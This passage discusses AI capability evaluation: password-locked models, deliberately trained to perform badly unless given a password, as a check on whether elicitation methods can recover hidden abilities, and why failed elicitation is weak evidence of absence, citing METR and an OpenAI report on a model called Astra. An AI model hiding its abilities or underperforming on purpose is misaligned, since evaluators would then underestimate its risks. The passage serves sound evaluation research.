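Password-locked models are an imperfect guide to ordinary base models. They were trained to do badly, while a base model usually fails because its training text made another continuation more likely. The base model's failure may be easier to overcome, as the two-token openings suggest. But if a method can't recover an ability known to be there, its negative results on other models are weak evidence that they lack the ability. METR suggests testing an evaluation on a password-locked model for the same reason.

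A negative result is most useful when the tester reports which methods failed, how much effort went into them and whether they worked on a model known to have the ability. Even then, it is usually safer to conclude "we did not find this ability" than "the model lacks it". Incomplete evidence that a model has an ability calls for the same caution. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported large advances in its coming model Astra and concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. That is a weaker claim than saying Astra had them, but it can be reason enough to act under a policy that treats test scores as lower bounds.
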